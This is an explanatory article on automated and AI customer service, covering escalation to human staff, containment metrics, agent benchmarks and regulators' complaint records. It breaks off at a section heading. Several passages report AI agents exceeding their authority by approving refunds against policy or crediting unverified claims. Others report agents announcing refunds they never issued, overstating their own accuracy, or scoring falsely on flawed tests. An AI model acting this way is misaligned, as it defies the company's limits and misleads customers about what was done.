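# Automated customer service and consumer protection: complaints, the right to reach a human, and liability for wrong answers

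## How automated customer service works

Automated customer service uses software instead of human representatives to handle customer requests, such as for a refund, a new card, or an explanation of a bill. An automated system may be a recorded phone menu, a chat window with ready-made answers, or a program that writes its own replies and changes the customer's account. Two failures have drawn the attention of regulators and lawmakers. Some customers cannot get past the software to a person, and some act on false information from the software. Much of the law on both dates from 2025 and 2026.

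### One wrong fee, three kinds of system

Suppose a bank charges a customer a $35 late fee on a card bill that she paid on time. If the bank uses the oldest kind of automated system, called interactive voice response, she phones and hears a recording that lists options by number. Banks adopted these systems to route calls to the right staff and to cut costs, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The menu can read out the fee but cannot check whether it was correct, because the system only matches a key press or a spoken word to the next recording. If an option leads to a human representative, that person checks the payment date and reverses the charge. If no option fits her problem, she hears the same menus again, in what regulators call a doom loop, an automated exchange that repeats without offering a way to reach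 a person.

The second kind of system uses the same logic in a chat window. In its 2026 analysis of *AB 1609*, a customer service bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection separates chatbots in which the customer clicks through a tree of buttons from rule-based ones, which search her message for keywords and return a stored answer. (ELIZA, the first documented chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, also matched patterns and got caught in loops.) If a customer types "you charged me a late fee but I paid on the 3rd", the software finds "late fee" and posts the bank's standard paragraph, which explains that the bank charges late fees when a payment is late but doesn't address her claim that she paid on the 3rd. The CFPB noted that such systems may start a dispute only in response to specific words or phrasing, so "I dispute this charge" might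 have brought up a form instead.

Some scripted chatbots can act on accounts. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, launched in 2020, followed scripted rules but could transfer money and accept a dispute over a transaction. Its designers had fixed in advance everything it could write or do. When a scripted chatbot gives a false answer, it is therefore usually because an employee wrote the answer incorrectly, let it go out of date or attached it to the wrong keyword.

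An AI support agent, the third kind, runs on a language model, so it can converse freely, and it may also be able to take actions. The European Banking Authority (EBA) defines "agentic AI" similarly in the glossary of its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), as systems that use large language models and perform specific actions with a high level of autonomy, under certain rules. When the customer writes the same sentence as before, the agent asks for details that confirm her identity, pulls up the account and finds a payment dated two days before the deadline. It searches the bank's internal policies for the rule on refunds, sends the command that reverses the fee, and writes to tell her that the $35 is being refunded. No person takes part, and nobody at the bank wrote the message in advance. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) points out that such an agent produces a sequence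 of operational actions as well as a conversation. Its errors can therefore move the customer's money as well as misinform her.

### The parts of an AI support agent

Companies rarely publish how their automated agents work, so the clearest public descriptions are of test environments built by researchers. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed, a simulated bank where an agent serves simulated customers who want to replace cards, dispute transactions or open accounts.

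A language model writes the replies. Its developer trained it on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next, and it uses those predictions to compose each answer piece by piece. It has no built-in record of a bank's current fees or a customer's payments, so it must receive that information as text during the conversation.

An automated agent gets some of the text it works from by searching policy documents. In a simulated bank used by Shi and colleagues, there are 698 of these documents, covering everything from savings rates to internal procedures for closing an account, and the average task requires about 19. The agent sends a query and gets back the ten best matches, or it browses the documents as files. When Shi and colleagues instead gave the models the whole collection at once, the best models completed only about 12% of the tasks, roughly half the best result with search.

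Tools are commands that the company's software lets the agent use, such as looking up a payment, freezing a card or reversing a fee. The model only produces text. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), for instance, the agent writes a tool's name and the necessary details on a separate line and receives a result that the customer does not see. Ordinary software has to carry out the command. *CXBench* (2026), another test of customer service agents, calls this software the runtime. The runtime also maintains the business records and logs what happened. Tasks at the simulated bank need between 1 and 33 tool calls, with an average of 9.5.

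The model receives the company's written instructions along with the conversation. The template for these instructions in *τ²-Bench* (2025) is a few lines long. It assigns the model the role of a customer service agent, leaves a space for the company's policy, and allows either a message or a tool call in each turn, but not both. It also includes the instruction "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy", whose two parts conflict when the policy requires a refusal.

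Limits of authority determine what an automated agent may do without a person. *PersonaChatBench* illustrates the range with 132 test cases, each with a correct outcome written by hand. In 71 of them, the agent must approve or refuse by rule. In 34, it must escalate by transferring the case to a human representative. In 12, the customer's memory of a fact is wrong and contradicts the company's record. In 10, the agent must verify the customer's identity before acting, and in the last 5, the right action depends on whether the customer persists.

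A company can impose such limits in the model's instructions or in software. An instruction that forbids refunds above $50 works only as long as the model follows it. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes the risk that an agent will go straight to approval, giving the customer what she wanted but breaking the company's rules. In its tests, agents whose prompts followed the structure of the workflow did better than agents with one fixed set of instructions. Software can enforce a limit more firmly. In *CXBench*, the agent prepares a draft, and by default the runtime software submits it only after the customer has confirmed the contents.

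### Where a false answer can arise

Problems can start before any customer writes in. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) simulates a retailer that wants a policy for its support agent and gives the developer a large collection of approved case transcripts, old emails, website captures and process slides. A few rules are known only to a manager, and some of the documents contradict each other. If the bank in the example has raised its refund limit by email but left the old figure on its website, an agent can quote the website accurately and still misinform the customer.

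Search is the next weak point. Using one standard search method, Shi and colleagues found that a strong model, Claude-4.5-Opus, retrieved 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning turned off retrieved only 28%. A missing document is dangerous because the model can still write a fluent answer without it. The CFPB warned in 2023 that the statistical methods behind language models are poorly suited to telling correct data from incorrect data. The resulting confident but unsupported statements are usually called hallucinations.

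Better search would help, but much of the problem would remain. When the researchers gave each model exactly the documents each task required, the best model completed only 39.7% of the tasks. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient search or an unwarranted assumption about a vague request, and about 14.5% came from policies and products that interact. In another 5% or so, the agent did things in the wrong order. For example, the simulated bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, but many agents handled the customer's two requests in the order she made them.

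A further 4% came from agents accepting a customer's claim without checking it. In one task, the system reports that a dispute is still under review, the customer says the bank has approved it, and many agents credit the money. This resembles the case of the $35 fee, except that the error favors the customer. An agent can also announce a refund that it hasn't issued, because sending a message and calling a tool are separate steps.

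How often this happens depends heavily on when the models were tested. In March 2026 the best model in Shi and colleagues' main tests completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single try, and no model completed more than 13.4% on all four of four tries. A leaderboard for the banking test run by Artificial Analysis, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, has since put the best score at 51.3%. The tasks are hard by design, and the score measures whether the accounts ended up in the right state, so it is a poor guide to how many ordinary customers hear something untrue. A plain fee refund is probably easier than most of the tasks. Still, the best agents fail about half of them, even though human reviewers had checked that they could be solved.

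### Why companies adopt these systems, and how many have

The obvious reason to automate customer service is cost. In 2023 the CFPB cited reports that a chatbot saved about $0.70 per contact compared with a human representative. AI support agents may not keep that advantage. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, more than many offshore human representatives, because data centers are getting more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidizing their prices, and harder cases use more computation. A forecast four years ahead is uncertain, but it is some evidence against assuming that software is inherently cheaper than human staff.

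The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credits chatbots with providing round-the-clock service, handling large volumes of routine inquiries and shortening average response times. Managers can track the effect through the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human representative, whether or not the problem was solved.

Customer service leaders are also under pressure from above, which 91% of them reported in a Gartner (2026) survey on plans for the year. In April and May, Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 such leaders and found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while total service budgets grew by 2%. Its analyst said leaders were shifting money away from labor and overhead to pay for AI. In July, Gartner (2026) reported that only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Customers' use of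 company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022, and they were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool.

Figures on how many companies use these systems vary a good deal, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, Nov. 2025 to Jan. 2026 | US firms | AI in any business function | 18% (32% weighted by employment) |
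| EBA, Sept. 2025 | Surveyed EU banks | General-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes | 55% |
| Netzwoche, Oct. 2026 | Swiss companies | AI agents in customer service | More than a third |

The Census figure of 18%, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), is nationally representative and counts all firms equally, regardless of size. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share reaches 50% to 60%. The banking figure, from the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), includes fraud alerts and software that helps human representatives, as well as chatbots and voicebots. The Swiss figure comes from an industry barometer covered in Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten gewinnen im Schweizer Kundenservice an Boden* (2026), and there too the agents mainly support staff. The California committee repeats a much higher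 estimate, that 80% of companies were using or planning to adopt customer service chatbots in 2025. That estimate comes from a vendor's blog and doesn't separate planned from actual use. None of these figures measures the share of customer contacts that an AI support agent handles from start to finish.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots in 2023, and that most of the industry relied on simple scripted ones. It estimated that over 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The bureau gave this as 37% of the US population, though that percentage fits the number of adults better than the total population.

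### Where a complaint can go next

If the bank never reverses the $35 fee, the customer can take her complaint outside the bank, but she usually has to complain to the bank first. An ombudsman, for instance, will normally give the company a set period to answer before opening a case, so it matters whether the chatbot registered her message as a complaint. The bodies she can turn to next, and their powers, differ by country and industry.

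| Who receives the complaint | What they can order |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Fines, changes in practice and refunds for whole groups of customers; seldom a ruling on one person's case |
| Ombudsman | Compensation or a correction in a single case, binding on the company in some schemes and only a recommendation in others |
| Consumer association | Nothing itself; it can advise, press the company and, in some countries, sue on behalf of many customers |
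| Small-claims tribunal | Payment up to a fixed ceiling, usually without lawyers |
| Court | Damages above that ceiling, and injunctions that stop a practice |

Regulators, ombudsmen and official consumer bodies also keep records of the complaints they receive. Much of the public evidence on how automated systems fail comes from these records, and the CFPB used its own in its account of chatbots.

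Some routes are closed to customers for certain complaints. Many US bank and card contracts send disputes to private arbitration instead of a court, though they often exempt small claims. Some statutes do not let customers sue. California's AB 1609, as it stood in April 2026, let only public prosecutors seek the civil penalty of up to $10,000. For a $35 claim, the free routes are the realistic ones, since the filing fee at a small-claims court can be as much as the claim itself.

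## How a case passes from software to a person

The customer who was wrongly charged a $35 fee doesn't need an ombudsman if someone at the bank checks her payment date. For that to happen, her case must be escalated to a human representative. The case includes her request, whatever the software has already found out or done, and the responsibility for answering her. Escalation is complete once the representative has taken on all three.

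By this definition, a promised callback becomes an escalation only when a person phones. A ticket is a stored record of the problem. A person may work on it, but software may also answer and close it. If the bank's general chatbot passes a customer to a billing chatbot, no escalation has happened, even if the second chatbot has a first name and a photograph.

Researchers sometimes define escalation more broadly. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into small checking programs, counts a reply as an escalation if it connects the customer to a person, opens a ticket for a human specialist or tells her that a person will get in touch. Giving her a phone number or an email address doesn't count, because she would have to start again on her own. The check covers only the agent's last reply, so it would record 1,000 escalations for a company that promised 1,000 callbacks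 and made 600.

### The steps, and where each one fails

The simplest trigger for a transfer is the customer's request for a person. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a rule proposed in New York City under which a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", would put the customer in line for a person. Other systems treat a request as one signal among several. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) tracks its own clarifying questions and the customer's requests for a person, then applies fixed rules to decide whether to transfer the case. This keeps stray keywords from adding unnecessary cases to the queue. But the record resets when the subject changes, so a customer who asks for a person and then describes her problem differently could have to start over.

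Companies can also have the software transfer a case to a person after failed attempts, or when the topic is on a fixed list. Contact Center Pipeline's trade article *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* advises managers to make the way out of the automated system impossible to miss after one or two failed tries, and to guarantee access to a person for matters such as fraud claims and botched service.

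An AI support agent may hand a case to a person because its confidence is low. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and AI agents, the agent then declares that it is abstaining and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The software then escalates the case to the right person or group. If a bank counts these reasons and finds many abstentions over late fees, its late-fee policy may be unclear.

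The last common trigger for a handover is distress. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports on an agent that questions customers and routes them. In testing, the agent made over 90% of the handovers it should have, and over 90% of the handovers it made were correct. Frustration is harder to score. The project's automated graders agreed with human graders only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

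Whatever the trigger, the most common failure is that the handover starts late or not at all. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that the system start the handover itself, before a frustrated customer has to ask for it repeatedly.

Next the software routes the case to a team. If it files the $35 fee under "payments" when the disputes team handles refunds, the customer explains the problem to someone who can only transfer her again. The software may need to look up the correct procedure before routing a case. Sierra, which sells AI support agents and builds tests for them, found that when simulated bank customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents again for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models kept following their original plan.

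The customer then waits in a queue. The handoff typically fails here because she gives up and leaves, or because she wrote at night when nobody was working. The New York proposal would require an estimate of the wait and would let the company offer a callback or a message instead when the line is unreasonably long. Even a customer who reaches a representative may not get their full attention. At the Chinese shopping site Taobao, human representatives handled about three chats at once in 2024, and in an average chat of under eight minutes they spent about three and a half minutes looking at something else.

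The conversation history should be passed on with the customer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum to include: the original request word for word, what the agent has tried and where things stand, the reason for escalating, a saved state from which work can resume, and a suggested next step clearly labeled as such. Commercial products cover part of this. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation and relevant data, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The documentation for these products doesn't show that anyone checks whether the person receiving the case has understood it. A familiar failure is that the customer has to repeat everything, but a wrong summary may be worse. If a bank's agent wrongly writes "customer paid late and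 asks for a goodwill refund", the human representative starts from the bank's mistake.

The person who takes over the case needs the authority to fix the problem. If she has the same refund limit as the software and has to follow the same script, the customer gets the same refusal. At Taobao, human representatives and the AI agent worked from the same standard procedures. Some limits apply to everyone, and in those cases a transfer only wastes time.

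### What a trial at Alibaba found

The timing of the trigger can matter a great deal, judging by a field experiment at Alibaba, which owns Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 human representatives in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned them either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent on the standard chats and handle the rest. Monitoring software flagged chats that were beyond the agent's abilities or in which the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in on their own judgment.

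The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision. The table compares them with similar chats that a person handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical limit | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
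| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the software hit a technical limit, a person could rescue the chat, though it took somewhat longer. Frustrated customers fared much worse. The software tended to flag them late in the chat, and the human representatives who took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect a kind of learned helplessness, in which representatives try less hard because the chat already seems lost. Pay may also have played a part, since the quality bonus didn't apply to standard chats and an angry customer's rating of one therefore didn't reduce the representative's pay.

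The rows of the table are weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole, because Alibaba randomized the human representatives but could not randomize which customers got angry. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, but customers who became furious may still have had harder problems from the beginning. The agent was also an early one, which Alibaba then considered suitable for less than a tenth of its chats.

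With fewer standard chats to handle, the supervisors gave more attention to the difficult ones that never went to the agent, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. So automation can improve human service if the company lets staff spend the time saved on harder cases, but the company could cut staff instead.

### The containment rate

Many companies aim for the outcome in the bottom row of the Alibaba table, a chat that ends quickly and without a human representative. The containment rate measures how often that happens, but it can be badly misleading.

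Suppose a company handles 10,000 chats a month, and in 7,000 of them the customer never reaches a human representative. Its containment rate is 70%. But if 1,500 of those customers gave up, the software solved only 5,500 problems, or 55%. The dashboard doesn't separate solved problems from abandoned ones because, as Brinsa points out, it counts a success whenever a customer closes the chat without asking for a person. A customer who gives up waiting in the queue for a person also counts as contained.

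Suppose the company makes its contact button harder to find, and 500 of the 3,000 customers who used to reach a person give up instead. Containment rises to 75%, but the software still solves only 55% of cases, and 500 more people get no help. If the company instead puts a large button in the chat, all 1,500 customers who used to give up might reach a person. Containment then falls to 55%, which looks like a serious failure to a manager with a containment target, even though service has improved. The extra 1,500 cases also cost the company $9,000 a month, at $6 for each case that a person handles.

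For the same reason, a high escalation rate doesn't prove that the software is bad. *Agentic Metacognition* calls the belief that it does a common misconception in the industry.

Even the 55% may overstate how well the software does, since some customers leave satisfied with a false answer. A company can check by counting how many customers come back. At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and people had handled the great majority of those chats. A closed chat is therefore weak evidence that the problem was solved, whether software or a person answered. Repeat contacts also miss the customers who give up, so a company that wants to know whether it solved the problem has to ask them or check the result, such as whether the fee came off the bill.

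### When handing over is worth the money

Suppose a human representative costs $6 per case and a wrong answer does $60 of damage. If the software has a chance p of being wrong, letting it answer costs $60 × p on average, so passing the case to a person is cheaper when p exceeds 10%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the general rule that an agent should escalate when its probability of being right falls below 1 − c/w, where c is the cost of a person's time and w is the cost of a wrong answer. Here that threshold is 1 − 6/60, or 90%.

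The company, however, may not bear the whole $60. Suppose it loses $15, in later calls and lost business, and the customer loses the other $45. The company's own threshold is then 6/15, or 40%. When the chance of error is between 10% and 40%, the company saves money by letting the software answer, but the company and the customer together would lose less with a person. At 25%, for example, the company expects to lose $3.75 by not escalating, which is less than the $6 a person would cost. The customer expects to lose $11.25, so a $6 conversation would avoid a combined expected loss of $15.

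If the company's share of the damage drops below $6, it has no financial reason to escalate a case, even when it knows the answer is wrong. This can happen without malice or bad engineering, because an agent tuned perfectly to the company's own costs would not escalate such a case. The law can make the company pay for more of the damage or let the customer decide when to escalate. Later sections discuss both remedies.

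Real systems use the company's costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation software, bases the cost of an undetected error on the business a company loses when customers leave. It sets the cost of human review at about 64% of that cost. Under the simple rule above, software with those costs would keep every case where its chance of being wrong was below 64%.

The rule also assumes that people don't make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which deals with a junior AI agent that can pass a task to a senior one, corrects for this by including the senior's reliability in its formula. If human representatives are right 95% of the time, the two thresholds in the example rise from 10% to 15% and from 40% to 45%. The formula also includes a penalty for carrying on, which favors early escalation. For a customer, that penalty would include the time spent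 rephrasing her question. A long queue for a representative would favor staying with the software.

### Whether models know when to hand over

An agent can only apply a threshold if it can estimate roughly how likely it is to be wrong. If its threshold is a 10% chance of error and it overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points, it will keep cases whose true chance of error is as high as 30%.

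DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and films. Each model made a prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that type. By varying the accuracy given in the hint, the researchers could find the level at which each model escalated half the time.

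The results varied widely, even between two models from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini started keeping cases instead of passing them to a person at about 53% accuracy, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. In the example with $60 of damage, the right figure is 90%, so GPT-5-nano would come close and GPT-5-mini would keep far too many cases. A company that swapped one model for another to save money could unintentionally change how many customers reach a person.

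Without the hint, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on comments.

When researchers told the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, the share of its choices that were correct rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length first. Training on worked examples of the calculation brought it to practically 100%, even on a type of decision the model hadn't trained on. But when the trained model wasn't given a figure for its accuracy, it made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Nobody supplies that figure in a real chat about a late fee. The models tested were also mostly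 small, none of the tasks was customer service, and newer models may well judge their own accuracy better.

### Testing agents on simulated customers

The best-known tests of AI customer service agents come from Sierra. One of them, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), simulates a retailer and an airline. A language model plays a customer with secret instructions, such as to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one. The agent being tested has the company's policy, a set of tools and a database of orders or bookings. The agent passes if its messages contain any information the customer needed and the database ends up exactly as it should, regardless of how polite the agent was.

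A company gets the same request again and again, so the researchers also measured pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate tries. If it succeeds in c of n tries, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that succeeds in three of four tries has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 50% (3/6), and a pass^4 of zero.

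In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight (pass^8) was below 25%. It seems to have relied heavily on common sense in the retail tasks, since its score fell by only 4.4 points when Yao and colleagues removed the retailer's policy from its instructions. Removing the airline's policy, which has more unusual rules about baggage and cancellations, lowered its score by 22.4 points.

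Scores have risen steeply since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on a corrected Japanese version of the airline, retail and telecom tests. The latest figures for the simulated bank described earlier come from Artificial Analysis.

| Simulated company | Best score when first tested | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 90.7% (Claude Fable 5) |
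| Retailer | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 85.1% (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Telecom company | Added in 2025 | 99.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Bank | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but the gain is far too large for that difference to explain. Performance on the banking tasks is still inconsistent. In an update some months after the launch, Sierra found that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of them on a single try and 20.6% on all four tries.

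Automated agents handle phone calls less well than text conversations. In *τ³-Bench* (2026), Sierra tested voice agents on simulated callers who had accents, background noise and bad connections, and who often interrupted. The voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they reply. The most common problem came at the start of the call, when an agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't confirm who was calling.

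All these scores call for some caution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that does nothing scored 38% on the original airline test, because many tasks call for a refusal, which leaves the database unchanged. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) flags at least eight airline tasks that conflict with the airline's own policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation without a qualifying reason. Yano and colleagues estimated that about 10% of airline and retail tasks are invalid. They also found that the scoring software discarded empty replies as technical errors. One small model scored 93.3% on the airline tasks despite returning nothing in half of its attempts. When those attempts were counted as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, while the strongest models' scores barely changed. The tests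 also use simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

The original test has a more basic gap in how it measures escalation. Transferring a customer to a person doesn't change the database, so an agent that rightly refuses a refund can get the same score as one that needlessly transfers the customer or one that should have transferred her and didn't. Some newer work grades the escalation decision directly. *SCOPE* checks whether the agent's decision to escalate or not matches what the conversation warranted. *AutoMetrics* (2025) uses a graded scale that takes off points for missed and unnecessary transfers.

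Whether a transfer is unnecessary depends on whose rules apply. The policies in Sierra's tests tell the agent to transfer a customer only if it can't handle the request itself, so asking for a person isn't enough. The telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* adds that the agent should first try its best to solve the problem. *XYEval* (2026), which studies agents that give in to bad suggestions, includes a customer who wants compensation for a flight he has already taken. The agent correctly refuses, but transfers him when he demands a supervisor. *XYEval* treats this as giving in to an aggressive customer. Under a law that entitles customers to a person on request, the transfer would be correct.

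## What regulators' complaint records show

Customers can lose money or miss deadlines because of automated systems, and the complaint records of regulators and consumer associations show fairly clearly what kinds of harm occur. The records are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because the published figures mostly sort complaints by product or type of dispute, not by how the company answered the customer. The CFPB in 2023 and the China Consumers Association in 2026 both reported growth in complaints about automated systems, but neither gave a number.

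### Four kinds of harm

The two bodies described eleven such complaints in detail. In eight of them, the software couldn't solve the problem, and the company offered no working way to reach a human representative who could.

One of the eight came from a Ms. Wang, whose electronic door lock failed on June 23, 2026, leaving her family of three outside, including a hungry baby of about six months. The lock beeped when she entered the right code but stayed shut, and neither a key nor a power bank helped. She had already asked the company several times to deal with faults in the lock. This time, its after-sales service connected her only to an AI system, and after about 50 minutes she paid a locksmith 100 yuan, or about $15. The China Consumers Association, the national consumer body, included her case in its analysis of complaints for the first half of 2026. Zhongxin Jingwei's *中消协点名AI客服转人工不畅、网贷不规范催收等*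 (2026) published much of that analysis. Most of the harm to her was the 50-minute wait, which would not appear in a record of financial losses.

A company can also send a customer from one channel to another without resolving his complaint. In another of the association's cases, a Mr. Zhou bought an online game pass, then found it was for the wrong server region. He hadn't claimed or used any of the items, and he asked for a refund or a swap. The company's AI system sent him back and forth between its mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and its service accounts. He also tried the phone but never reached anyone.

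Other customers are harmed by a quick answer that is untrue or that misleads them by leaving out something that would have changed their decision. In April 2026 a Mr. Gong was looking at a used Nissan in a car broker's app. The broker's AI system, Xiaogua, told him that the price of 28,700 yuan (about $4,250) included the fees for transferring and registering the car, so he paid a deposit of 2,000 yuan. A salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer, and Gong demanded his deposit back. The published complaint doesn't show whether the software or the salesperson was right about the price, so either could have misled him.

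Breaking a promise made in a chat is a separate harm, since the promise may have been made in good faith. In January 2023 a customer told the CFPB that a company's chat service had promised to open a dispute and provide a conditional credit within 48 hours. The following Tuesday there was no credit and no dispute. The customer went back, got the same promise, waited another 48 hours, and was in a third chat when writing the complaint. The customer described chatting with an "agent", which may have been a person following a script. The CFPB's discussion of the case covers both chatbots and "highly scripted representatives".

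A more recent case certainly involved software. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes what happened to Amy Pollick after hackers emptied her PayPal account. The company's assistant, which identified itself as generative AI, offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times. Pollick spent two weeks trying to recover $125 and got it back only after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted PayPal for her. The story comes from Elliott's column, not from a regulator's records, but it shows that a system that converses freely can still fail to act on a request for a person.

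Some companies openly refuse to honor promises made by their AI systems. The Chinese association described businesses whose systems had made clear commitments about fees, discounts or after-sales terms. When customers relied on these commitments, the businesses replied that an AI answer didn't represent the company's position, or that text from an algorithm had no legal force. The association disagreed, saying that the output of a company's own AI system is part of the service it provides.

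The remaining harm occurs when a company fails to notice that a customer is invoking a legal right. Disputing a charge or a debt may trigger duties for the company, even if the customer doesn't use the legal term. A person who had received a debt collection notice told the CFPB in June 2020 that the debt didn't exist. The phone system kept prompting for account details, and the online chat kept directing the customer to log in. "I don't have an account, how can I login?" the customer wrote. The CFPB quoted this as an example of a doom loop, but it also shows how a company can miss a dispute altogether. The company's software was built for account holders, and someone who denies owing a debt may well not have an account.

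This harm is probably the hardest for customers to recognize. Ms. Wang knew she was standing outside her door, but a customer whose message never started a formal dispute may believe it did until the fee or the debt comes back.

### The CFPB's study of bank chatbots

The CFPB published the first official account of these problems in June 2023. The bureau drew on complaints the public had sent it about financial products and on a market review it assembled from banks' announcements, press articles, academic papers and industry estimates. It quoted eight complaints, with company names removed.

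| Date of complaint | What the customer wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | To deny a debt | Phone and chat demanded account details that the customer didn't have |
| Jan. 2022 | A quick answer about an unusual situation | The chatbot repeated a page of frequently asked questions |
| Feb. 2022 | To contact the company | The chatbot froze, and the phone numbers led to automated systems |
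| Apr. 2022 | To contact a bank about an account | The app's chatbot asked over and over which account it was |
| June 2022 | The release of money on hold | Bots answered in place of a person |
| July 2022 | To pay a card bill due that day | The virtual assistant went in circles, and the customer expected a late fee |
| Oct. 2022 | To clear up a block on a credit report | Two weeks of calls reached nobody, and a mortgage refinancing stalled |
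| Jan. 2023 | To dispute a transaction | The chat service twice promised to open a dispute, and none appeared |

Most of these customers had fairly ordinary requests. The one from July 2022 had an excellent payment record and was trying to pay on time. The expected late fee would have been a wrong charge caused by the software's loop, whereas the customer in the $35 fee example turns to the software because of an earlier wrong charge.

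Two of the complaints, from February and April 2022, are about software that didn't work. The CFPB suggested that a bank might tolerate this because it spends more of its development money on features that promote its products than on making the chatbot reliable. When the chatbot fails, customers who have no other way to get help are left without any.

There was much less evidence of harm from false information. The CFPB warned that chatbots "sometimes get the answer wrong", but it supported this with tests of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and quoted no customer who had lost money because a bank's chatbot invented an answer. The closest case is the October 2022 complaint, in which an automated phone line confirmed that the customer's credit report was open when the mortgage company still couldn't access it. Most banks were using simple scripted chatbots at the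 time, so it isn't surprising that customers complained mainly about software that couldn't help them. In 2023 the harm from fluent false answers was largely a prediction, but by 2026 the Chinese association was reporting complaints about it, including the one about the used car.

The bureau also considered which customers were most at risk. People with limited English may struggle with a system that requires particular phrases or was trained on only a few dialects. Borrowers usually can't choose their mortgage servicer, the company that collects their payments, and nobody chooses a credit reporting company, so unhappy customers of either can't easily leave. Even where customers have a choice, they seldom learn how hard it is to reach a person until something goes wrong. The CFPB argued that companies in such markets have a strong incentive to save money on service and little reason to pass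 the savings on.

The bureau was less convincing on fees. It suggested that companies might prefer automated systems because such systems are less likely than a person to waive a charge, but the source it cited was an article about software that sets rents. The complaints it quoted don't show whether the suggestion is true.

The study also covered security, mostly with examples from outside banking. In 2018 attackers put malicious code into a chatbot on Ticketmaster UK's payment page. The breach affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards. In 2022 scammers posing as the delivery company DHL used their own chatbot to request extra shipping fees. These are real harms, but making human representatives easier to reach would not have prevented either one.

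The CFPB wrote that complaints "increasingly" described problems with chatbots, but didn't say how many did in any year. It said only that "several" customers had complained about doom loops. It didn't compare banks, or compare customers who used a chatbot with those who spoke to a person. Its only percentage on how customers felt came from a survey in a *Forbes* article about holiday customer service, in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a person after the chatbot failed them. The survey wasn't specific to bank customers, and its figures don't come from complaint records.

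The study ended by inviting people to complain to the bureau if they couldn't get answers because they couldn't reach a human. If people did so, complaints about chatbots would have increased afterward even if the chatbots had not changed.

### What later US records add

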